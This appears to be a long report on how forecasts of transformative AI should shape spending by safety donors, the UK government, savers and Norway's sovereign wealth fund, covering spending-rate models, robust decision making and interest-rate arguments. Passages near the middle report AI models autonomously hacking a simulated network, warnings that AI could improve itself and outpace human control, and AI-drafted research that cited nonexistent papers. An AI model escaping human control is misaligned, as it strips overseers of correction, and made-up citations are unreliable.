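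A patient fund could fail in many ways. A war could destroy it, its trustees could abandon its purpose, or that purpose could turn out to be wrong. The world could become so rich that the money no longer matters, or humanity might not survive to spend it. When Covid-19 arrived, Trammell still thought patient donors should save for a crisis with longer-lasting effects, because governments and impatient donors would pay for one that did most of its damage within a few years.

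*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of how donors divide early and late spending when they support the same cause but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing at first and impatient ones spend nothing later. Patient donors know that others will fund the cause today, so they save for the years after the others' money has run out.

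Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor who gives $10 billion now to poor people, who invest it at 7% a year. By 2126 they would have about $8.7 trillion, as much as a foundation that had waited. If they would rather spend some of it today, a donor who waits is overruling them. This argument has less force for AI safety, because many of the people who would benefit aren't born yet and can't say what they prefer.

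The chance of early arrival is a bigger problem for patient funders in this field. Ord's one-in-five chance over five years is about 4.4% a year. If money is useless for safety once transformative AI arrives, a fund earning 7% a year grows in expected value by only about 2% (1.07 × 0.956 = 1.023). On Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of arrival between 2029 and 2033 is about 15% a year, so the same fund would lose about 9% of its expected value each year. Waiting a century to spend the money makes sense only for a funder who thinks transformative AI is very unlikely to come this century, or who expects the money to be useful afterwards.

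### How fast a safety funder should spend

Neither calculation allows for diminishing returns. A donor who spends everything this year will soon run out of good projects, so she should spread her spending out. Cook and Corlouer built a model to find the best rate for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder has three stocks:

- Money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending.
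- Research includes safety knowledge and skilled researchers. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 1.23 times as much, and about 3% of the stock becomes obsolete each year.
- Influence over AI developers also has diminishing returns. It halves in about three years without new spending, and becomes more expensive as competitors appear.

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (*S*). The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at time *t* follows an S-shaped curve,

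*Q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

where *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success and *l* sets how steep the curve is. When preparedness is low, a little more barely helps. Near *S*₀ it helps a lot, and beyond that the benefit fades again. If *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, and *δ* is a yearly discount for other catastrophes, the funder chooses her spending to maximise

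∫ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *e*^(−*δt*) d*t*

The table gives the best average annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% every year.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
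| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, and concluded that they should spend at least 5%. If safety is hard, funders must spend quickly when AGI is near to have any chance of success, but when it is far off they do better to let their money grow until they can afford enough work for further spending to raise the chance of success sharply.

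They also tested the effect of an unmistakable warning before AGI. If it came six months ahead and the funder could spend 10% of her money in that time, the result improved by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it improved by 56%. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning made it better to spend more before the warning came.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook set many of them after about five minutes' thought. It leaves out safety research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, and assumes the funder can't delay AGI. Spending in the model peaks after the most likely year for AGI, which a reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found absurd. The late peak is less odd than it looks, because on Kokotajlo's forecast there was a 73% chance that the most likely year would pass without the AI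 he was predicting, and the funder would then still need money.

The model's treatment of growth is a more serious fault. The funder's capital initially grows by 20% a year because the movement's money had grown at about that rate since 2015. But much of that growth came from new donors, who would have arrived whether or not existing donors had saved. Only the investment return is a reason to wait, and it is far below 20%. Correcting this would probably raise the best spending rate further.

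*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a model that favours much slower spending than Cook and Corlouer's. Its best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is likely to come early. Under its best schedule, funders save everything while AGI looks far away, spend about 3% a year around the median date, and spend less after that. One reason for the difference is that this model gives value to money left over after AGI arrives, whereas Cook and Corlouer's gives it none. This is the same disagreement over *W*, which a funder cannot settle with a better model.

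### What Coefficient Giving has done

The largest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Cook and Corlouer calculated that it had given $243.5 million to reduce risks from AI between August 2015 and late 2022, split fairly evenly between research and influence. That is about $34 million a year, or less than 1% of the $4 billion they thought the whole movement had set aside for AI safety. Their model implied that this rate of spending was far too slow.

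The saved money was also less safe than the model assumed. The model, published on 24 October 2022, included $17 billion belonging to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half of the movement's $32.3 billion. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks later. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the value of the best plan by 31%. A funder who saves money for a late arrival also risks losing it before then.

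Open Philanthropy later conceded that it had expanded its technical safety grants too slowly. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research over five months, with more available for strong applications. That pace equals $96 million a year, about five times its average before 2022. If the movement's AI budget shrank in proportion when Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared, it fell to about $1.9 billion. Spending $96 million a year would use 5% of that, which is the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's range and well below the 25–35% they recommend to somebody who expects AGI around 2030. The 5% estimate is uncertain because the $40 million was an offer rather than a yearly budget, and because Moskovitz's wealth has changed since 2022.

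Funders don't always spend slowly by choice. Cook and Corlouer noted that funders lacked both staff to assess applications and projects that could use large sums well. Doubling the budget does not double the number of experienced researchers, and it takes years to train new ones.

This limit will matter more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Its charge for matching employees' donations was $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, eight times what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in its first seven years. Only some of that money will go to safety, but MacAskill and Taylor expect that if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, the field will be rich but unable to spend most of its money in time. A donor can hedge by paying now for people who can assess grants and train researchers. They would be useful within a year or two if transformative AI comes early,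 and would help the field use the rest of the money if it comes late.

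## Government preparation: the United Kingdom since 2023

A government takes longer to respond to a change in expected AI timelines than a donor, who can change her grants within a year. It has to persuade its finance ministry, pass laws and recruit staff while running hospitals and paying pensions from the same budget. Its officials also have to agree with one another, which is difficult when forecasts for AGI range from the next few years to the second half of the century.

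### Planning without a forecast

RAND developed a method called robust decision making for this problem. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual approach, in which analysts make their best forecast and officials choose the policy that suits it. With that approach, officials argue about the forecast when experts disagree, and the policy fails when experts agree but are wrong.

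Robust decision making tests a plan, often the existing one, to find the futures in which it fails. Officials list their goals, options and main uncertainties. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and search the results for the conditions that separate failure from success. Officials then change the plan, weighing the trade-offs of each change, and repeat the tests until the plan performs acceptably in most futures.

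RAND used this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 possible futures up to 2030. In about 120 of them, the cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed when three things happened together: rainfall fell by 10% or more, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

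The agency could reduce the failures to about 30 by taking the same first steps, checking the gap between supply and demand every five years, and acting if the gap passed a set limit. It also decided to recycle more water and store more from wet years, which left 25 failures. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the regular checks and the rule for acting on them.

The 120 failures do not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because the number depends on which futures the analysts included. RAND was also reporting the success of its own method, which it measured in a model. Governments would find the method harder to apply to AI because they have no equivalent of the water model. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a validated model of how technical abilities turn into changes in society.

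Officials can still apply the logic by hand. Suppose a government is considering a £10 billion system of retraining and income support in case AI puts many people out of work. It could build the system now, wait until jobs disappear, or spend £1 billion now on the law and computer systems, then spend the £10 billion only if needed. The table gives invented total costs, in billions of pounds, including the harm to workers who lose their jobs before the system is ready.

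| Plan | Sudden job losses in 2028 | Gradual losses in the 2030s | No large losses by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Build everything now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare now, expand if needed | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Ministers don't need to agree on a single probability if they will accept any plan that costs at most £5 billion more than the best one in every future. Only the last plan meets that test. A minister who was sure of 2028 should still build everything now. RAND would call the last plan robust because it does acceptably in every future, though it contains a hedge, since the £1 billion is wasted if the job losses never come.

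### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues took a similar approach to AGI in April 2026. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is.

A common argument gives early dates extra weight. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid too early for testing laboratories and technical staff, which would be useful anyway. The opposing argument is that preparation uses money and attention needed for present problems, and that premature rules favour large companies that can afford to comply. Nobody can count the inventions that such rules prevent, so officials tend to overlook them. The argument for early dates can also justify almost any spending, because a possible catastrophe outweighs any budget.

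The two sides disagree mainly about whether preparation leaves something useful behind. A team of skilled testers does, so the case for early dates is much stronger for the testers than for a badly designed licensing law, which may not.

Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that governments invest in technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress and international forums, whatever their views on timelines. Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not. They also recommend a different signal for each policy area.

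| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model shows a dangerous ability, even before its release | Being caught unprepared costs more than building test facilities too early. |
| Research, skills and computing | Continuously | These take years to develop, and stopping and starting is wasteful. |
| Jobs and retraining | When measured job losses, wages or productivity change | Officials can match the response to the effect, if they have built the system beforehand. |

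The last row is the riskiest, because sudden automation could cause mass unemployment before the statistics showed it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that new benefits and retraining programmes take years of legislative and administrative work.

They also disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the text. Human researchers directed the work, checked it and corrected errors, including citations of nonexistent papers. They found no sign that the models' mistakes biased the analysis in one direction, but could not rule out blind spots shared by the models. The study is therefore more useful as an overview of existing arguments than as independent evidence for any of them.

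### Whether RAND's triggers have fired

Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise any strategy based on the late arrival of transformative AI if, for example, AI completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. A two-week project, at about 80 hours, is 16 times as long. A year later, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network, the hardest test the UK's AI Security Institute had designed. GPT-6.2 Astra did it without help in just over five hours, and the institute said the models had carried out original security research.

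This is strong evidence of autonomy, but it doesn't settle whether the trigger has been met. The network had no human defenders, and breaking into it is a different task from building software. The five months the institute spent making the test don't show how long a human attacker would need to solve it. RAND also doesn't specify how often a model must succeed, or whether it must succeed on a company's real code, where Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks than benchmarks imply.

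The evidence on AI research is more direct. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister on 29 November with figures from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the business site Inc. Russia has summarised.

| Way of counting | Share of AI research | Above half? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is substantially involved (Anthropic) | More than 90% | Yes |
| Claude does most of the work, under supervision (Anthropic, August 2026) | 26% | No |
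| AI works with no human involvement (Anthropic) | None | No |
| Hours of work by AI agents, compared with all hours worked (OpenAI) | About 85% | Yes |

The last row is a calculation. The average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work each day, on top of her own day's work. This figure overstates AI's contribution if much of the agents' work is repetitive or discarded.

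The 26% figure is probably closest to what RAND meant, and it was below 1% in February. If it kept rising by 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% in February 2027. If it instead kept multiplying by the same factor every six months, it would pass 50% by early October 2026. Both companies assess their own work, so nobody outside can confirm the date. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* adds that people still set research priorities and judge the results, and that progress could slow down or speed up.

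AI wrote most of the words in RAND's own study, but people made the important decisions, so the work could count as largely automated or hardly automated at all, depending on the definition.

The water agency's trigger worked better because the agency could measure the gap itself and had agreed what to do when it grew too large. Neither is true of the AI triggers. Sarma and colleagues warn against responding to them automatically, because AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones without much change in policy, and officials can't know in advance what the right response will be. Their caution is reasonable, but a trigger that commits nobody to act may lead only to more discussion.

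### Britain's scenarios and its testing institute

According to *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers on science, developed its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, published it in 2025 and has since replaced it because AI and geopolitics had changed so much. The scenarios in the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* combine six uncertainties, including what the best models will be able to do, who will own them, how safe they will be and how people will use them.

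The new set, from June 2026, has five scenarios, ranging from slower progress than expected to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). That range covers most of the disagreement between forecasters, although all five scenarios end in 2030 and so leave out later dates. The office says departments have used the scenarios widely, but wide use does not show that the scenarios changed any decision. The scenario document is labelled "not a statement of government policy".

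Britain's more important investment was in people who can test AI. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when it put more emphasis on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute tests the most advanced models, often before their release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, calls it an internationally recognised centre of expertise but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily and don't have to act on what it finds.

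The autumn 2026 Budget gave the institute another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. That would pay for about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate. The institute doesn't need to train its own models, but it has to recruit from the same small group of experts as Anthropic and OpenAI.

The government also relies on those companies in its new £165 million biosecurity programme, which is to receive up to £200 million in credits and access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may be worth more than the public money. If the government has to restrict one of these companies, it will put part of its programme at risk.

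### The frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim. The government has still not introduced a bill to do this. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that it is struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. The law firm TLT (2026) notes that British policymakers still prefer practical guidance, most recently a risk-management toolkit for public bodies, to AI-specific regulation.

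In its report of 18 November, the committee identified ten resulting gaps. The government cannot, for example, demand access to a model, require a company to report an incident, or stop a release. Companies do not need independent checks of their safety claims, and staff who raise concerns have too little protection.

The government had already proposed filling one of the gaps through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that a new clause, proposed in October, would give it broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the government might struggle to enforce the clause against a company that refused to comply.

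Because laws take time to pass and enforce, governments have reason to start on them before anyone agrees when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a frontier AI bill takes two years from introduction to enforcement. The chance that transformative AI arrives in those two years is about 9% on Ord's forecast and about 50% on Amodei's hunch. Even at 9%, a power to inspect is worth having, because it is little burden if nobody uses it. A law that fixed detailed technical limits now would be riskier, because the models it described might be obsolete before it took effect.

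### Burnham's warning in November 2026

Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute said that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. It found no reliable evidence that present safety methods would work on much more capable systems.

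Recent cyberattacks made the subject urgent. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the work and pensions ministry had taken services offline after an attack, and that the National Cyber Security Centre expected Britain to need defences against an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Burnham said there was evidence that the ministry's attackers had used AI.

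10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the prime minister's response. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. The compact would cover human control, public benefit, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The institute is to publish proposed international standards first.

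The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and the institute thinks automated research could speed up AI sharply that year. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait for the summit. The standards will come sooner, but they are voluntary, and companies already publish their own voluntary commitments.

### Which measures depend on timing

The judgements below assume that each programme does what the government says it will.

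| Measure | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI scenarios | Robust | They cost little and would be useful on any timeline, if departments act on them. |
| AI Security Institute | Robust | Today's models already need testing. |
| Stronger cyber defences | Robust | Attackers are already using AI. |
| Biosecurity programme | Hedge | Much of its value depends on AI making biological attacks easier. |
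| Power to inspect AI companies | Hedge | It costs little if progress is slow and limits the damage if it is fast. |
| Research on AI and jobs | Hedge | It would give early warning of job losses that may not come. |
| Money for British AI companies | Bet | It pays only if AI develops slowly enough for them to catch up. |
| Putting off a frontier AI bill | Bet | It is cheap only if dangerous AI comes late. |
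| Relying on a G20 agreement in late 2027 | Bet | It assumes that nothing serious happens first. |

Support for British companies also has some value as a hedge, since foreign users can lose access to American models, as some Anthropic users did in June. But the £140 million in the Budget is far too little to replace those models.

### Growth, public services and the spending cycle

Concern for growth seems to have delayed legislation more than it has delayed spending. Using estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the committee calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output. A law that delayed that gain by one week would cost about £730 million, slightly more than the government's whole AI package in the Budget. Ministers may therefore hesitate to pass a law that could lead companies to withhold their models from Britain. The committee argues that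 a law would help growth because people won't adopt AI they don't trust, but neither side has measured the effect.

By techUK's count, security received £415 million of the Budget's AI package of about £700 million, although HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as a plan for growth, jobs and safety. This may be because a testing laboratory, unlike a restriction on companies, brings jobs and prestige as well as protection.

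Spending reviews set departments' budgets several years ahead, and the last one provided £200 million for AI testing and cyber defence. Downing Street says the Budget has added £500 million. Either officials had underestimated what they would need by a factor of more than three, or they had been unable to get it approved because public services also needed money.

Some of the new money will protect schools, hospitals and councils, so it also serves present needs. The government has given its own services less protection. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require health, energy and water providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government has promised only to review whether its own services should follow the new rules. Departments would have to pay for compliance out of their existing budgets.

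The largest omission is support for displaced workers. The Treasury has promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change work, which in RAND's terms means watching for the signal. But none of the Budget items that techUK highlights would fund a response that could support large numbers of people who lost their jobs at once.

### Singapore's permanent foresight units

Singapore's defence ministry adopted Shell's scenario methods in the late 1980s because its equipment had to last for decades, Peter Ho, an adviser to the government's Centre for Strategic Futures, explains in the Canadian magazine Policy Options. The prime minister's office set up its own scenario unit in 1991. The government now repeats national scenario exercises every few years and uses the results in the annual budget cycle. It added software that scans data for emerging threats in 2004 and founded the centre in 2009.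 Several ministries then created their own futures units.

British departments can ignore the AI scenarios, whereas Singapore's ministries are expected to use theirs when they plan their spending. Singapore also keeps large reserves, which it used for a S$20.5 billion rescue package in the 2008 financial crisis. Reserves can help in a crisis that nobody predicted. Britain, which has had at least three prime ministers since 2023, would find it harder to protect such a system from changes of government.

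Ho helped run these programmes, and he gives no measure of how often they improved a decision. He also concedes that scenarios cannot cover events nobody has imagined. His best example is Marina Bay, a new business district on land that Singapore reclaimed from the 1970s to the 1990s and began to build on in the mid-2000s. Planners could review that project every five or ten years and still correct their mistakes, but AI may be changing too fast for reviews that far apart.

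## Retirement savings and funds with obligations decades away

Singapore's reserves helped in 2008 because money still bought things. A 38-year-old saving to retire in 2055 can't be sure that money will still buy things then. If transformative AI arrives first and goes badly, she may be dead, or no one may be enforcing her right to her savings. If it makes everyone rich, she will have saved unnecessarily. But if AI takes over most work and its owners keep the proceeds, her savings may be her only income. In the earlier formula, *W* could be zero or many times *V*.

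### Advice from people who expect a singularity

Believers in a coming singularity have long disagreed about pensions. Fox (2011), in *Planning for the End of the Era*, traced the disagreement to different ideas of what a singularity is. Those who expect technology to keep accelerating, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil does, should buy shares now, because machines will gain value as they replace workers. Those who think nobody can predict what comes after a singularity have no reason to believe a pension will matter. Those who expect a machine to improve itself far beyond human intelligence would rather spend their money and time on making that machine safe. Fox reported that staff of the Singularity Institute, a charity that held this last view, had no retirement savings plan.

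Fox suggested a hedge that combined ordinary investments, shares in new technology and donations to research on a good outcome. The ordinary investments have done well so far. Tangen (2026) says in *The Finance Speech* that global shares returned about 11% a year in dollars over the past fifteen years. At that rate, $1,000 would have grown to about $4,800. Nicolai Tangen runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which had expected 7% a year, and he calls its share returns "largely luck".

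*How to plan for a radically uncertain future?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that people's saving can be at odds with their beliefs about the future. The poster put the most he could each year into his 401(k), an American workplace pension account, but thought there was less than a 1% chance that the money would matter by the time he could withdraw it. One reader had stopped contributing to his own 401(k) and bought a rural house with a generator and stores of food. Another thought a 401(k) invested in index funds was already the best choice for any future in which the stock market survives. A third reader put the chance of only gradual change at between 50% and 70%.

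The argument reached a wider public in January 2026, when Elon Musk said on a podcast, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected AI and robots to provide everyone with whatever they wanted. In RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026), the founder of a New Zealand fund manager called this poor advice and a major risk for most people. His business depends on people's savings, but he has a point, since only 55% of American adults have enough put aside for three months' expenses. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026), the columnist Allison Schrager, who is optimistic about AI and owns an index fund, replied that even AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

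Musk may also be wrong about how AI would affect the value of wealth. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that factories and data centres become more important relative to people when AI can replace labour, and that society then has less reason to look after people who own no capital. Whether a pension gives its holder a useful claim on that capital depends on who ends up owning it and whether the law still protects small shareholders.

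### How much less to save

A simple model shows how much a belief in transformative AI should change the amount a person saves. Suppose she will work for forty years and be retired for twenty, earns no interest and has no other pension. Let *q* be the chance that her savings turn out not to matter, because she is dead or already has plenty. If she thinks each doubling of her yearly spending does her the same amount of good, she should save (1 − *q*)/(3 − *q*) of her pay.

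| Chance that savings won't matter | Share of pay to save | Yearly spending in retirement if they do matter, as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 75% | 11% | 22% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1% |

Someone who puts the odds at 50% should still save three-fifths of what she would have saved otherwise. The LessWrong author should save almost nothing if he really means 99%, so his behaviour suggests that he doesn't quite believe his forecast, or that he values the tax relief.

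The chance in the first column is also smaller than the chance of transformative AI, because money may still matter after AI arrives. If she gives AI a 60% chance of arriving before 2055 and thinks money will still matter in a third of those cases, *q* is only 40%, and she should save 23%. Saving too little is worse than saving too much, because someone who saves nothing and turns out to need the money has no income for twenty years, while someone who saves 20% unnecessarily has still lived on 80% of her pay.

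She can also change her mind later, since an American can usually take money out of a 401(k) early by paying income tax and a 10% penalty. Making up for years without contributions is harder, because she would also have to replace the investment growth she missed.

### What interest rates might reveal

If most people shared these beliefs, they would save less, and lenders would become harder to find. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea in a forum post to ask what financial markets expect of AI, then developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They look at the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation.

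The standard formula, called the Ramsey rule, is

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *ηg*

where *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer spending now), *m* is the yearly risk of death, *g* is the growth of spending, and *η* measures how much people dislike having more in some years than in others. With 1% impatience, no extra risk of death, growth of 2% and an *η* of 1, the real rate is 3%.

Chow and colleagues define successful transformative AI as technology that raises world growth above 30% a year. If everyone expected 30% growth next year, the real interest rate would be 31% (1 for impatience, 0 for extinction risk and 30 for growth), because people about to become much richer would want to borrow against their future income. If they instead expected ordinary growth of 2% and a 4% risk of extinction, the rate would be 7% (1 + 4 + 2), because people have less reason to save for a year they may not live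 to see.

Nobody is certain that either explosive growth or extinction will happen, so long-term rates would rise much less than if people were sure. Consider a bond that pays a fixed sum in thirty years, when investors think there is an even chance that growth will jump to 30% within the first ten. If it does jump, people would be more than 120 times richer by the end than they would otherwise have been, and the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. Investors would therefore pay about half as much for the bond, which would raise its yearly yield by 2.3 percentage points, from 3% to 5.3%. An even chance of extinction would have the same effect. If *q* is the chance of either outcome, the yield rises by about −ln(1 − *q*)/30.

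Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked government bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years, and found that higher yields preceded higher growth. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. They also found a clear link between growth and interest rates in each of three other tests, which used changes in surveys of expected growth, news about valuable patents, and professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But all this evidence comes from ordinary growth, so it can't show what investors would do if they expected 30% growth.

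The original post gave two possible explanations for the low real rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans at the time. Either transformative AI was unlikely within that period, or markets were badly wrong. The same test works with any later yield. By the formula above, each percentage point that AI adds to the thirty-year rate implies roughly a 26% chance of transformation or extinction in that period. If investors shared Ord's median of 2038 and expected 30% growth to follow, the thirty-year rate would be at least 2.3 points higher than without AI.

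It is hard to know what the interest rate would be without AI. If *η* were 2 instead of 1, the formula would give 5% in an ordinary economy, almost the same rate as it gives for an even chance of transformation when *η* is 1. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates, so a moderate rise would be weak evidence that investors expect transformation.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that the value of extra savings depends on the kind of growth AI brings. A rich pensioner will have little use for another pound if AI mainly makes today's goods cheaper, but she may want every pound she saved if it leads to an expensive treatment for ageing.

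### Saving more because wages may disappear

Chow and colleagues' argument also leaves out workers' fear of losing their wages. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI replaces all human labour and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of that AI labour is proportional to (*k*/*K*)^*λ*, where *k* is its wealth when transformative AI arrives and *K* is the average. If *λ* is 0, all households get the same share. If it is 1, a household 10% richer than average gets 10% more, and if it is 2, 21% more.

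People therefore save to get ahead of one another. Shares in companies and other productive capital count towards a household's claim on AI labour, but bonds don't, so borrowers have to offer much higher interest to attract lenders. The table gives real interest rates in the first year after people start to expect transformative AI. Each range covers two forecasts of when it will arrive, one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus.

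| How much wealth decides control of AI | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*λ* = 0) | 3.1% | 5.7–7.2% |
| In proportion (*λ* = 1) | 9.9–16.3% | 12.2–12.5% |
| More than in proportion (*λ* = 2) | 10.5–17.7% | 12.9–14.1% |
| Much more (*λ* = 4) | 10.9–18.5% | 13.3–15.4% |

The first row is essentially Chow and colleagues' case without extinction. In that case, people save less, and they run down the economy's capital for the first 5 to 12 years. In the other rows, they initially save about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Nobody gains from this, because all households in the model start equally rich and save equally, so their shares of AI labour stay the same.

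The model exaggerates the race in two ways. It assumes that every household believes the forecasts, whereas most savers have never looked at one. It also assumes a fixed amount of AI labour, so one family can gain only at another's expense, but in practice companies can build more data centres.

Maresca's newer work reaches the opposite conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which he allows people to differ from one another. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero and the extra return investors require for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. One plausible reason is that many people would fear for their incomes and pay a great deal for safe assets. If he is right, low bond yields are not evidence that investors doubt transformative AI.

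One economist has thus calculated short-term interest rates of up to 18.5% under some assumptions about who owns what, and almost zero under others. A saver can't learn much about AI timelines from bond yields until economists settle which assumptions are closer to the truth. Chow and colleagues think share prices are no better as a guide, because faster growth would raise profits but also make investors value distant profits less, and fear of extinction would lower prices.

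### Norway's sovereign wealth fund

Large funds have to choose investments before they know how transformative AI will develop. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil money abroad for future generations, was worth more than 22,000 billion kroner (about $2.4 trillion) in August 2026. It pays for a quarter of this year's national budget. A fiscal rule limits that spending to the fund's expected return after inflation, about 3% of its value a year.

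Norges Bank Investment Management, the branch of the central bank that manages the fund, publishes a yearly test of how the fund would cope with disasters. *Stress testing* applies four scenarios to the investments the fund held at the end of 2025. For each scenario, analysts estimate the changes in dividends, interest rates, inflation expectations and the extra return investors want for taking risks, then work out how those changes would affect each type of asset.

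| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Property and other real assets | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment fails to raise productivity | −53% | +10% | −16% | −35% |
| The world splits into rival economic blocs | −49% | −5% | −27% | −37% |
| Investors lose faith in one region's government debt | −39% | −15% | −34% | −32% |
| Extreme weather ruins harvests | −24% | −10% | −21% | −20% |

The AI scenario tests only the possibility that AI disappoints. In it, the fund loses about 7,400 billion kroner, and bonds reduce the loss because central banks cut interest rates. None of the scenarios includes the arrival of transformative AI. The managers choose scenarios by likelihood and severity, and say they will leave out some catastrophic but very unlikely events. A test of successful AI would also be hard to write, since Chow and colleagues' argument implies large losses on long-term bonds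 and Maresca's newer model implies gains.

The AI scenario has become much more severe. The estimated loss was 18% a year earlier, according to Norges Bank's letter to the finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*. Over the following year, more of the world's stock market value came to depend on a few companies and their spending on AI.

The larger loss has not led to a change in the portfolio. Norges Bank advised the ministry against limiting the share of any country, industry or company, and concluded that the fund must accept the risk. It gave three reasons. Stricter limits on single companies would have lowered returns since 1994. Companies outside the technology sector also depend on AI, so a limit on that sector would not cover them. And if a large company split in two, a limit on its size might no longer apply. Norges Bank did suggest considering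 more investment in assets that aren't traded on a stock exchange, but building up those holdings would take years.

The fund's main protection is a rule that keeps about 70% of it in shares. In the AI scenario, shares would fall to about half of the fund's value, and managers would have to sell bonds and buy roughly 2.7 trillion kroner of shares to restore the 70% share. That would pay off if the market recovered within a few years, as it did after a brief sell-off of AI companies in early 2025.

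If transformative AI permanently raised share prices, the same rule would work against the fund. If shares doubled and everything else stayed the same, the fund would have to sell about 4,400 billion kroner of them. The rule is therefore sensible for ordinary booms and crashes, but it is also a modest bet against a lasting rise in share prices.

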